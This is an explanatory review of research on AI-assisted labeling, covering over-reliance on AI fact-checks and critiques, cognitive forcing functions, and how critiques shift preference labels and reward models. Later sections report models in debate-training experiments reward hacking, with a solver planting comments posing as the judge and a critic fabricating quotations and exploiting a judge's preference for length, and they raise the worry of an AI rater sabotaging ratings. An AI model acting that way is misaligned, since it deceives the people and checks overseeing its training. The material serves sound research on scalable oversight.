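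They also suggest that people and AI together may be harder to fool than either alone, because a person might notice an error that the AI rater always misses. This is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it. Confidence-based routing would offer little protection against such errors, because if an answer reliably fools the AI rater, the rater's confidence will be high and no person will see the answer. To catch these cases, a developer would also have to give people a random sample of the confident verdicts.

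A different argument, made by Jain and colleagues, is that people are by definition more accurate than AI on questions of human preference. When Bridgers, Jain and colleagues posted about the research, a reader objected that people give different answers in different contexts and sometimes disown their own answers. The reader added that a sufficiently capable AI could predict what a committee of people would decide, so the committee would not need to meet. Bridgers and colleagues replied that they meant people are the source of information about human values, however hard it is to elicit. Someone would still have to check whether the AI's predictions were accurate, and keep checking as values change.

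That reply is a good reason to consult people, but not to have them rate every answer. Bridgers and colleagues accept that people could do less once a check showed the AI to be accurate. The argument also has little bearing on questions that don't depend on anyone's preferences, such as whether a program has a security hole or a date is wrong.

Their remaining reason is that a capable AI rater might deliberately sabotage the ratings, and society has much more experience guarding against dishonest people than against dishonest AI. A higher accuracy score for the AI doesn't remove this worry, because an AI could do well on a test and behave differently later. To guard against sabotage, people have to judge independently of the AI. They have little independence if they mostly edit the critic's list, or if the AI's own confidence determines what they see.

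## How the form of assistance changes over-reliance

In most of the experiments described so far, the people who deferred to an AI had seen its conclusion, which was an answer, a suggested figure or a list of flaws. These experiments don't show whether any help from an AI makes people less careful, or only help that includes a conclusion. Jain and colleagues tested this by showing separate groups of raters different parts of the same AI's work.

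### Nine versions of one fact-check

The AI rater from their routing experiment worked in stages, and the researchers could show or hide the text from each stage. In an example they give, the AI checks a sentence about vitamin C in strawberries. Its output has five parts:

- search results, with links and short snippets from the pages it found
- quotations selected from those pages, including one that adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day and one that 100 g of raw strawberries contain 58.8 mg
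- reasoning, which lists the factual claims in the sentence and explains how the quotations support each one
- verdicts ("Accurate") on each claim and on the whole sentence
- confidence, given as "high (95%)"

Eight groups saw different selections from these parts. A ninth saw two fact-checks, complete except for the AI's confidence, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. A tenth worked without help. Here, "leading" assistance includes any of the AI's verdict, reasoning or confidence, and "evidence-only" assistance includes just the search results and quotations.

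The reasoning in the strawberry example compares 58.8 mg with the daily 40 mg to conclude that strawberries are a good source. It leaves out another of the selected quotations, which gives a range of 5 to 50 mg per 100 g. The low end of that range is only an eighth of the daily amount. The conclusion may still be right. A rater who has only the quotations has to compare the figures and is more likely to notice that they disagree.

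Each rater belonged to one group, and the groups averaged 72 people. Each person rated about 36 sentences. The main results cover the 280 low-confidence sentences that routing sends to people. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these sentences.

The researchers repeatedly warned the assisted raters. In the tutorial, they said the assistant was still learning and could make mistakes. They showed its output in a blue box labeled "experimental", under a warning that it could be misleading, and marked each verdict "could be incorrect".

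### Right and wrong verdicts

The warnings didn't prevent over-reliance. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did very well when the AI was right, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when AI right | Accuracy when AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | no clear change | no clear change | 68.7% |
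| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% (calculated) | 69.8% |
| The same, with confidence as well | 84% | significantly lower | no clear change |
| Two opposed fact-checks | no clear change | no clear change | 64.9% |

Evidence-only assistance with quotations was the only kind that helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. It was also the only kind that significantly raised overall accuracy. The two opposed fact-checks neither helped nor hurt. Jain and colleagues point out that raters in this group had twice as much text to read as any other group, so the raters may have ignored it. They add that they hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides.

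The accuracy formula from the first section shows how the columns fit together:

$$\text{quotations: } 0.605 \times 79.3 + 0.395 \times 64.0 = 73.3$$

$$\text{reasoning and verdicts: } 0.605 \times 86 + 0.395 \times 45 = 69.8$$

$$\text{unaided: } 0.605 \times 71.3 + 0.395 \times 61.5 = 67.4$$

The first result matches the reported accuracy exactly. The 45% in the second line is the value needed to reach the reported 69.8%, and is not itself a reported figure.

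The third line helps resolve an inconsistency in the paper, which gives unaided accuracy as 69.3% in a chart caption but 67.3% in the appendix. The split figures agree with the appendix, so 69.3% is probably a misprint. With 67.3% as the baseline, quotations raise accuracy by six points rather than four.

The same figures show when leading assistance would be worth using. If *c* is the share of items on which the AI is right, and raters' accuracy in each case stayed the same, the percentages would be

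$$\text{reasoning and verdicts: } 45 + 41c \qquad \text{quotations: } 64 + 15.3c \qquad \text{AI alone: } 100c$$

Raters who see the AI's reasoning and verdicts become more accurate than raters who see quotations when the AI is right on about 74% of items. But at about 76%, the AI alone becomes more accurate than the raters who see its reasoning and verdicts. This leading assistance would therefore be the best choice only in a very narrow range. Raters' accuracy would surely change on easier sentences, so the exact percentages mean little. But the problem is more general, because leading assistance works best when the AI is usually right, which is also when a developer needs raters least.

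### How firm the distinction is

Jain and colleagues conclude that raters over-rely when they see the overall verdict together with either the reasoning or the confidence. They found no significant over-reliance among raters who saw the verdict alone, or the reasoning without a verdict.

The groups with and without significant over-reliance are not clearly separated. The statistical model estimated a drop of 0.356 for the group that saw the verdict and confidence, just large enough to be significant. The largest estimated drop among the groups without significant over-reliance was 0.343. A larger sample might have shown significant over-reliance there too.

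The advantage of quotations should be treated with some caution, because with nine kinds of assistance to compare, one could easily look better than no help by chance. Raters who saw only the evidence were significantly more accurate than those who saw the opposed fact-checks or the verdict with confidence, but not significantly more accurate than those given the other kinds of assistance. The pattern across the two halves of the data is stronger evidence. Raters who saw more of the AI's conclusions gained more accuracy where the AI was right and lost more where it was wrong.

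Quotations aren't neutral either, because the AI chose them. A program confirmed that each quotation appeared word for word on a web page, which rules out invented quotations but not misleading selection. An AI can also select good evidence and then draw the wrong conclusion from it. Jain and colleagues classified each sentence by whether the AI's final verdict was right, so some sentences in the "wrong" column probably came with good quotations. This may be why raters did no worse in that column.

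### Routing with quotations, and practiced raters

The researchers repeated the quotations condition with 264 people from the whole pool to get enough ratings for a majority vote. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, the majority was right 84.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the unaided majority in the first round. Confidence-based routing reached 91.3% accuracy, significantly better than the 89.3% it achieved with unaided raters. The difference is about 38 more correct verdicts among the 1,918 sentences.

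Some of this gain probably came from practice. All raters from the earlier rounds could take part again, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this experience may have helped. Individual raters who saw quotations were right on 75.1% of the low-confidence sentences. In a later round, individual raters with no help were right on 74.1%, up from 67.3%.

In that later round, quotations no longer made a significant difference. Routing was right 90.3% of the time with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw quotations. Showing raters the full output, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now did harm overall. It lowered individual accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%, and routing with these raters was right 88.9% of the time, still above the AI's 87.7%.

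Practiced raters can presumably find good sources alone, so the AI's quotations save them little work. Following a wrong AI verdict also hurts their accuracy more, because they are more likely to have reached the right one themselves. If this carries over to critiques, a developer who tests a critic on new labelers could overestimate how much it will help the same people a few months later. The comparison is imperfect because people could join more than one group in the later round and some had used the assistant before.

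### The cost of checking

Warnings tell people that an AI can be wrong, but they don't make its errors any easier to find. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. A simple version of the idea is that checking is worthwhile if

$$P(\text{AI wrong}) \times \text{value of a correct answer} > \text{cost of checking}$$

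If a correct answer earns a labeler 50 cents and a check always catches a mistake and leads to the right answer, then checking an AI critic that is right 80% of the time adds 10 cents to the labeler's expected pay, compared with accepting its answer. If the critic is right 95% of the time, checking adds only 2.5 cents. Labelers therefore have less reason to check a more accurate critic, and each of its remaining errors may be more likely to go unnoticed.

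Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed route. When the AI was wrong, the route always passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could see the mistake.

Over-reliance here means the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, including errors they would have made alone. A highlighted route reduced this share on the largest mazes, which took the most work to solve unaided, but not on small or medium ones. Written directions such as "left, left, up" were no better than a bare suggestion, because participants had to trace them through the maze. In a small follow-up, the highlighting turned blue where the route crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted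 a wrong exit.

Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct maze earned 50 cents rather than 1 cent. Jain and colleagues offered to double raters' hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time, and found no reduction in over-reliance. The bonus seems to have made people try harder, since unaided raters improved from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences the AI got wrong. But raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unaided raters with the same bonus.

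The difference probably comes from the task. Extra effort is enough to find the mistake in a maze, but a rater who spends more time on a plausible but false argument may find nothing that exposes the error as clearly as a wall does. In the fact-checking results, every form of assistance increased the time per sentence, and search results alone increased it most, which also doesn't fit a simple account in which assistance works by saving effort. Quotations may have helped partly because they led raters to visit the linked pages.

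The easiest way to check code is often to run it. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave 17 people programming tasks with AI-written solutions to choose from. Eight used an editor that continuously displayed the value of each variable. The other nine could run the code but had to add print statements to see the values inside it. These values are evidence about the code that doesn't include an AI's verdict on it.

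On two tasks with a fixed set of solutions, all six failures were in the group without the live display. Three people accepted a faulty program and three ran out of time before they finished checking. The difference wasn't statistically significant on either task (*p* = 0.206), which is unsurprising with so few people.

The task was to find the most common pair of letters in a text and settle ties alphabetically, but all three faulty programs ignored the rule for ties. One participant chose a faulty program partly because a comment in it described it as settling ties alphabetically, which it didn't. The participant had run the program on just one input without noticing the tie.

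### Attaching something to check

A fact-checking assistant can leave out its verdict and still show useful quotations. Removing the verdict from a critique is harder, because stating a flaw is already a verdict. If a critique leaves out that the `startswith()` check accepts files in `/safedir_old`, it can do little more than highlight the line. Highlighting would direct the labeler's attention without supplying a conclusion, but the labeler would have to work out the problem alone.

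A developer could instead keep the claim and attach something that makes it cheap to check. For code, this could be a test. The first section described one real flaw and one hallucinated flaw in a function that should open only files inside `/safedir`. A critic could attach one line to each claim:

```python
get_file("/safedir_old/notes.txt")    # opens the file
get_file("/safedir/../etc/passwd")    # raises FileAccessError
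```

The first line confirms the real flaw. The second shows that the other complaint is false, because the function rejects the path that supposedly bypasses it. Like the wall in the maze, the test makes the critique easy to check. A labeler who runs both lines doesn't need to know how `os.path.abspath()` works.

A test shows what a program does, but the labeler still has to decide whether that matters. For example, a failed attempt to write to the file would confirm the critic's other complaint, that the function only reads, but the complaint would still be a nitpick. A test also would not settle the disputed warning about the library name `Crypto`.

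A quotation is the natural thing to attach to a summary or factual answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sources reduced people's over-reliance on a language model's incorrect answers and increased appropriate reliance on its correct ones. The researchers add that junk sources or broken links presumably wouldn't help. This result can be consistent with the finding that raters over-relied on reasoning and verdicts even with quotations alongside, because the comparisons differ. Sources can make an AI's answer safer to use than the same answer without them, while people can still do worse with the answer and its sources than they would alone.

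Researchers have tested evidence-only assistance mainly in fact-checking. No published experiment appears to have compared it with full critiques for labelers who judge code or summaries. The live-programming study comes closest for code, but it did not include a critic. In the 2022 summary experiment, the quotations accompanied critiques that already stated the flaw.

### Asking for a judgment first

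Another approach shows labelers the same critique, but only after they have made a judgment. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes people think it through. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of delaying or withholding an AI's suggestion against designs that showed it immediately. The 199 participants looked at a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements. In one version, participants chose before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and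 in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

| Correct ingredient identified | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| When the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse in those cases than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because forcing apparently also led people to reject more correct suggestions. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and the other rates had stayed the same, forcing would have lowered overall accuracy from about 66% to 63%.

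The three versions didn't differ significantly from each other, and the main results combine them. The experiment is therefore better evidence for slowing people down in general than for asking them for a first judgment. People with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy demanding mental work, benefited more on the full task, which included choosing a replacement.

Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce how much AI recommendations biased psychiatric assessments of violence risk. The failure was clearest among people low in need for cognition. In another study it cites, showing part of the AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with giving no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked better. Withholding information is therefore not always safer, since a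 person may need the whole solution to find its error. Researchers are still trying forcing functions on newer tasks, including AI plans for writing assignments. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much friction can increase mental effort and lower performance or trust.

When labelers write critiques, judging the work before reading the AI's critique keeps their own search for problems independent of the AI's list. This benefit didn't apply to the meal task, but it is why Tufano and colleagues recommend judging first in code review. Judging first wouldn't help a labeler assess a claim about an unfamiliar library, though, because the labeler would still lack the necessary knowledge.

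### What reviewers prefer

People don't necessarily like the forms of assistance that protect them from mistakes. In the meal experiment, people who trusted the system more and were more eager to use it tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

Programmers also seem to prefer having the AI go first. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with ten employees of WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. Each reviewed two real code changes, one with an AI that supplied a summary and a list of possible problems at the start, and the other with an AI that only answered questions. The researchers included the on-demand version partly because Tufano and colleagues had found that AI comments draw attention away from the rest of the code.

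Most participants preferred the AI-led version, especially for large changes or code they didn't know. Some preferred to ask questions when they knew the code well or wanted full control. One said he would let the AI do most of the work on small, low-risk changes. People who don't know the code benefit most from a summary but are also least able to tell when it is wrong.

The experiment didn't measure how many problems the participants found, so it can't show which version led to better reviews. One participant guessed that a team missing ten problems might miss only two with such a tool. Another worried about becoming "a bit colored" by the AI's suggestions and missing something else. This participant suggested looking for problems first and then asking the AI whether there were any more.

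Reviewers' own impressions are a poor substitute for that measurement. Tufano and colleagues gave some developers a complete list of the planted issues. Those developers found far more of the issues than developers working alone, but were no more confident in their reviews. Someone choosing how to show critiques to labelers would learn more by planting flaws in some answers and false claims in some critiques than by asking labelers which display they prefer.

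## What critiques do to preference labels and the models trained on them

A critique affects a trained assistant only if it changes a preference label. Most experiments so far have measured the flaws people reported or the questions they answered correctly. A few have examined the labels, and fewer still have examined models trained on them.

### A second look at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues had a version of CriticGPT criticize a large share of the ChatGPT training answers that one labeler had called flawless. When it reported a problem, another labeler reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the labeler said CriticGPT had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, second labelers gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

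Most of the answers weren't code, so the critic was working outside the subject it had trained on. Labelers also didn't automatically accept its critiques. In the other 76% of cases, they read about a supposed problem but didn't lower the rating substantially, presumably because they thought it was false or minor.

Some of the 18-point gap probably comes from real flaws that the first labeler had missed. But part of it may come from the way the critic selected the cases. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, while the 6% seems to cover "flawless" answers in general. Let *f* be the share of those answers that the critic flags. Let *h* be the share of the poor ones, as an unaided second labeler would judge them, that the critic flags. Without seeing any critique, second labelers would then mark down this share of the flagged answers:

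$$6\% \times \frac{h}{f}$$

If the critic flagged a quarter of the answers and caught all the poor ones, the result would be 24%, so the whole gap would come from selection and the critiques would have changed nobody's mind. If it flagged 60% of the answers and caught 80% of the poor ones, the result would be 8%, and the critiques would account for the other 16 points. McAleese and colleagues don't report how many answers the critic flagged.

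Persuasion may also have contributed. Labelers may lower a rating because of a hallucinated flaw they can't check, or treat a nitpick as serious because the critic made it sound serious. Persuasion may also partly explain why average ratings in the 2022 summary experiment fell from 5.6 to 4.9 with assistance.

### Separating discovery from persuasion

To remove the effect of selection, researchers could assign labelers at random to review the same flagged answers with or without the critique. To measure persuasion, they could add answers known to be sound, such as programs that have passed thorough tests and an expert's inspection, and attach false critiques to them. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

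| | Marked down without a critique | Marked down with a critique |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the critic flagged | 12% | 24% |
| Sound answers with a false critique | 2% | 10% |

Here the critiques account for 12 points of the original gap, and selection accounts for the rest. False critiques lower the ratings of an extra 8% of sound answers. If experts find that half of the flagged answers are sound, about 4 of the 12 points (0.5 × 8) come from persuasion and the other 8 from real flaws.

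The false critiques should come from the critic's own output, with experts identifying which flaws it hallucinated, because complaints invented by researchers might be easier to dismiss. They should also appear about as often as in ordinary work, since labelers who keep seeing false critiques will become more suspicious than usual.

### The abandoned comparison test

Saunders and colleagues first tried to measure the effect of critiques on preference labels directly, before settling on critique-writing as the task. Labelers compared answers with or without critiques, and the researchers checked their choices against those of a panel of five unassisted labelers. Human-written critiques significantly improved agreement with the panel, but the gains from model-written critiques were small and within the noise. Assistance did make labelers faster at comparing answers, though not at writing critiques.

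The team gave up this design because it needed too much labeling, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose unassisted labelers agree with the panel 75% of the time. Researchers would need about 250 comparisons in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 85%, and about 3,100 to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 78%. Every comparison also needs five panel votes.

The result for human-written critiques shows that a critique can improve a preference label, at least as this panel measured it. But the panel worked without help, so it could miss the same flaws as the labelers. If all five members overlooked a flaw that a critique revealed, a labeler who used the critique to choose correctly would be marked wrong. The test therefore couldn't detect whether critiques correct mistakes that labelers share, which is the benefit that matters most for training.

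Saunders and colleagues chose summaries by people's ratings of how serious the critiques were, and the results also give a rough idea of what training might do. Choosing from four summaries worked better than choosing from two. Choosing from eight may have been worse than choosing from four, although the data were noisy. With more summaries to choose from, one is more likely to have a serious flaw that the critic missed, and the method favors that summary. Training an assistant creates much stronger pressure toward answers with missed flaws.

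### Random and consistent errors

Saunders and colleagues expect critiques to be more useful where people are misled in systematic ways, because random mistakes average out. But critiques can also create systematic errors.

Suppose labelers compare pairs of encryption programs. The better program in each pair checks the authentication tag and imports its library under the name `Crypto`. The worse program skips the check and uses a different library name. Without a critic, labelers choose the better program 90% of the time, and their errors are random. In 1,000 pairs, they choose it about 900 times, give or take 10. The reward model's formula converts the 90% rate into a lead of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2 points. Even if labelers were right only 60% of the time, the better program would lead by 0.4 points, so the order would still be correct.

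Now suppose a critic attaches a false warning about the name `Crypto`, and this reverses a share *r* of the labels that would have been right. Labelers then choose the better program in 0.9 × (1 − *r*) of pairs. This falls below one half when

$$r > 1 - \frac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 0.44$$

| Correct labels reversed | Better program chosen | Its lead in the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | +2.2 |
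| 20% | 72% | +0.9 |
| 44% | 50% | 0.0 |
| 60% | 36% | −0.6 |

In the last row, the reward model learns the wrong order, and more labels make it more confident in that order. This can happen even if the critic doesn't make the complaint every time. If the critic makes it in 80% of pairs, the order reverses once the complaint flips more than 56% of the otherwise correct labels in those pairs (0.44 ÷ 0.8).

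The threshold is lower on harder tasks. The false complaint has to reverse a third of the correct labels if unaided labelers are right 75% of the time, but only a sixth if they are right 60% of the time. Critics are meant for hard tasks, where labelers are also least able to recognize a false complaint.

Real training data would probably reduce the damage. If labelers prefer programs that check the tag in other pairs, where the library names don't differ, the reward model could learn to reward the check and penalize the name. The assistant would then learn only to avoid the name, which is harmless. The danger is greater when the criticized feature is itself what makes the better program better.

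The same arithmetic also supports using critics. Suppose labelers choose the better program only 40% of the time because few of them think about the tag. If a critic points out the missing check and this reverses just over a sixth of the wrong labels, most labels will favor the better program (exactly a sixth gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5). McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases while adding new ones, and that new consistent biases could make the trained assistant worse.

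### A critic trained on labelers' approval

False complaints could become more common if the critic learns from labelers. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT with RLHF on labelers' ratings of critiques. This teaches a critic to write what labelers approve of, which matches the truth only when labelers can recognize it. If they can't refute the warning about `Crypto`, they may rate it highly, and the critic will produce more warnings like it. Other labelers will then use those warnings to judge answers.

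Planting bugs makes the ratings more reliable. After planting a bug, the labeler rated three critiques by the critic and one made from their own description of the bug. They knew what a good critique had to mention, so they would likely notice if a polished one left it out. A more experienced reviewer also checked a random 14% of a typical labeler's tasks.

The researchers trained other critics on code without planted bugs, and these critics performed much worse in automated tests. The researchers suspect this was because labelers agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to refer to.

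But a planted bug helps labelers judge only the part of a critique that concerns it. If a critique identifies the bug and adds a false claim about a library, the labeler still needs to know the library to mark the critique down. A critic can therefore learn both to find real bugs and to make convincing false claims. Code that experts have confirmed to be sound would help labelers catch false claims, because any report of a severe flaw in it must be wrong. McAleese and colleagues did train on some unaltered code, but they didn't know whether it was free of bugs.

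Checking only the final verdict protects even less. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) examines reward models that write critiques before choosing the better of two answers. When training rewards only the correct choice, these models can guess it and still write false or trivial critiques. The researchers therefore use human-written critiques to judge the model's critiques, and train another model to extend this judgment to pairs without human critiques. This should discourage unsound reasoning, but it depends on the human critiques being sound.

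### AI judges with a critic

McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would compare assistants trained with and without critique-assisted labels. They considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better assistants. No published experiment appears to have compared them using human labelers since. Researchers have come closer by replacing the labelers with language models, which are much cheaper.

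*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model label a stronger model's answers as correct or incorrect. The stronger model wrote an answer and argued for it. In the debate version, the same model also acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, all with known solutions.

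The researchers measured label quality with macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect answers and averages the two scores, so a judge that approves everything does badly even when most answers are correct. The table compares judges that saw a critic to judges that saw only the answer's author arguing for it. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself.

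| Author and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 | Judge did its own checking, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

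In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critique instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to show which of these conditions matters more. The first result also depends on the prompt's wording, since the gain shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers used a simpler one.

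Where debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Elasky and colleagues consider approving wrong answers the most important error to avoid in training, because it rewards flawed work. A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

These results don't show that the judge was needed. In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic's output scored within three points of the critic's own verdicts. A developer might have obtained similar labels from the critic alone, as with the human-critic teams that did no better than their AI. Elasky and colleagues also didn't train a model on the labels, so their results don't directly measure the effect on an assistant.

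### Training with and without a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with and without a critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in favor. In the debate version, the same model learned to be both solver and critic. The critic argued against the solution before the vote and received the remaining share. If six votes favored the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

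Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its answers became less accurate. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge's ability to recognize correct answers held roughly steady for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy held up after the peak with a critic and declined without one. On tasks with no known answers, a developer couldn't tell when to stop training.

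The experiment is also the clearest evidence that a critic can learn to exploit whoever judges its critiques. In early trials without a word limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every time because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will usually learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it.

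Even with a limit, the critic learned to complain about ambiguous wording and rarely conceded that a solution was right. Its standard instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded only for opposing them. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic fabricated quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Training with this critic still produced more accurate solutions than training without one, so a critic can make many false claims and still be useful overall.

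Some of the less successful variants are closer to human labeling. When the judge compared two solutions, as a labeler does for a preference label, the solver learned to exploit it even faster than when the judge evaluated one solution without a critic. In preliminary tests, using a fixed critic, rather than one trained alongside the solver, gave results similar to or worse than using no critic. A critic that assists labelers also normally stays fixed while they work, although a developer can retrain it between rounds.

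In ordinary RLHF, the critic's work also ends before the assistant's training begins, so if the assistant finds a new way to exploit the reward model, no critic can flag it until the developer collects more labels. Kenton and colleagues' critic responded to each new solution during training, so their results support keeping a critic involved throughout training more than using one only to collect labels.

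Human labelers may also react differently from an AI judge, because they can learn to distrust a critic they catch inventing quotations, whereas the researchers kept their judge unchanged. But a labeler may have no way to check a claim about an unfamiliar library, while the judge could in principle work through any of these mathematics problems.

### Human labels made with AI tools

In June 2024, OpenAI said it was beginning to integrate models like CriticGPT into its labeling process. The announcement doesn't show how widely OpenAI later used them or whether they improved its assistants.

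Skywork AI, which develops publicly available reward models, lets labelers consult search engines and AI assistants but requires them to make the final judgment themselves (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *Skywork-Reward-V2*). Labelers must use a search engine to check facts, and they check code by having an AI run it.

Liu and colleagues tested how this help affected reward models trained on the labels. The same labelers labeled three similar sets of answer pairs, with different help for each set. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 across a group of benchmarks.

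| What labelers had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 (+0.4) |
| Also AI-written guidance on judging each pair | 72.1 (+1.1) |
| Full procedure, including search and AI assistants | 74.2 (+3.2) |

The guidance gave labelers the type of task, the qualities a good answer should have and instructions for choosing between the answers. It didn't include a critique of either answer.

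Before the test, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points. Differences between the sets could therefore explain the 0.4-point gain and most of the 0.7-point difference between the first two rows, but the full procedure's lead is too large to explain this way. That lead is good evidence that human labels made with AI tools can train a better reward model than human labels made without them. It doesn't show how much the AI assistants contributed, because the full procedure also added search and stricter checking rules.

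In a related test, Liu and colleagues found that filtering the training data with AI labels alone raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points, while filtering with human labels raised it by 2.3. The human labelers had ways to check the AI's claims before accepting them. Having people make the final decision was clearly worthwhile with the AI judges of early 2025, but those judges were weaker than current ones, so the difference might be smaller now.
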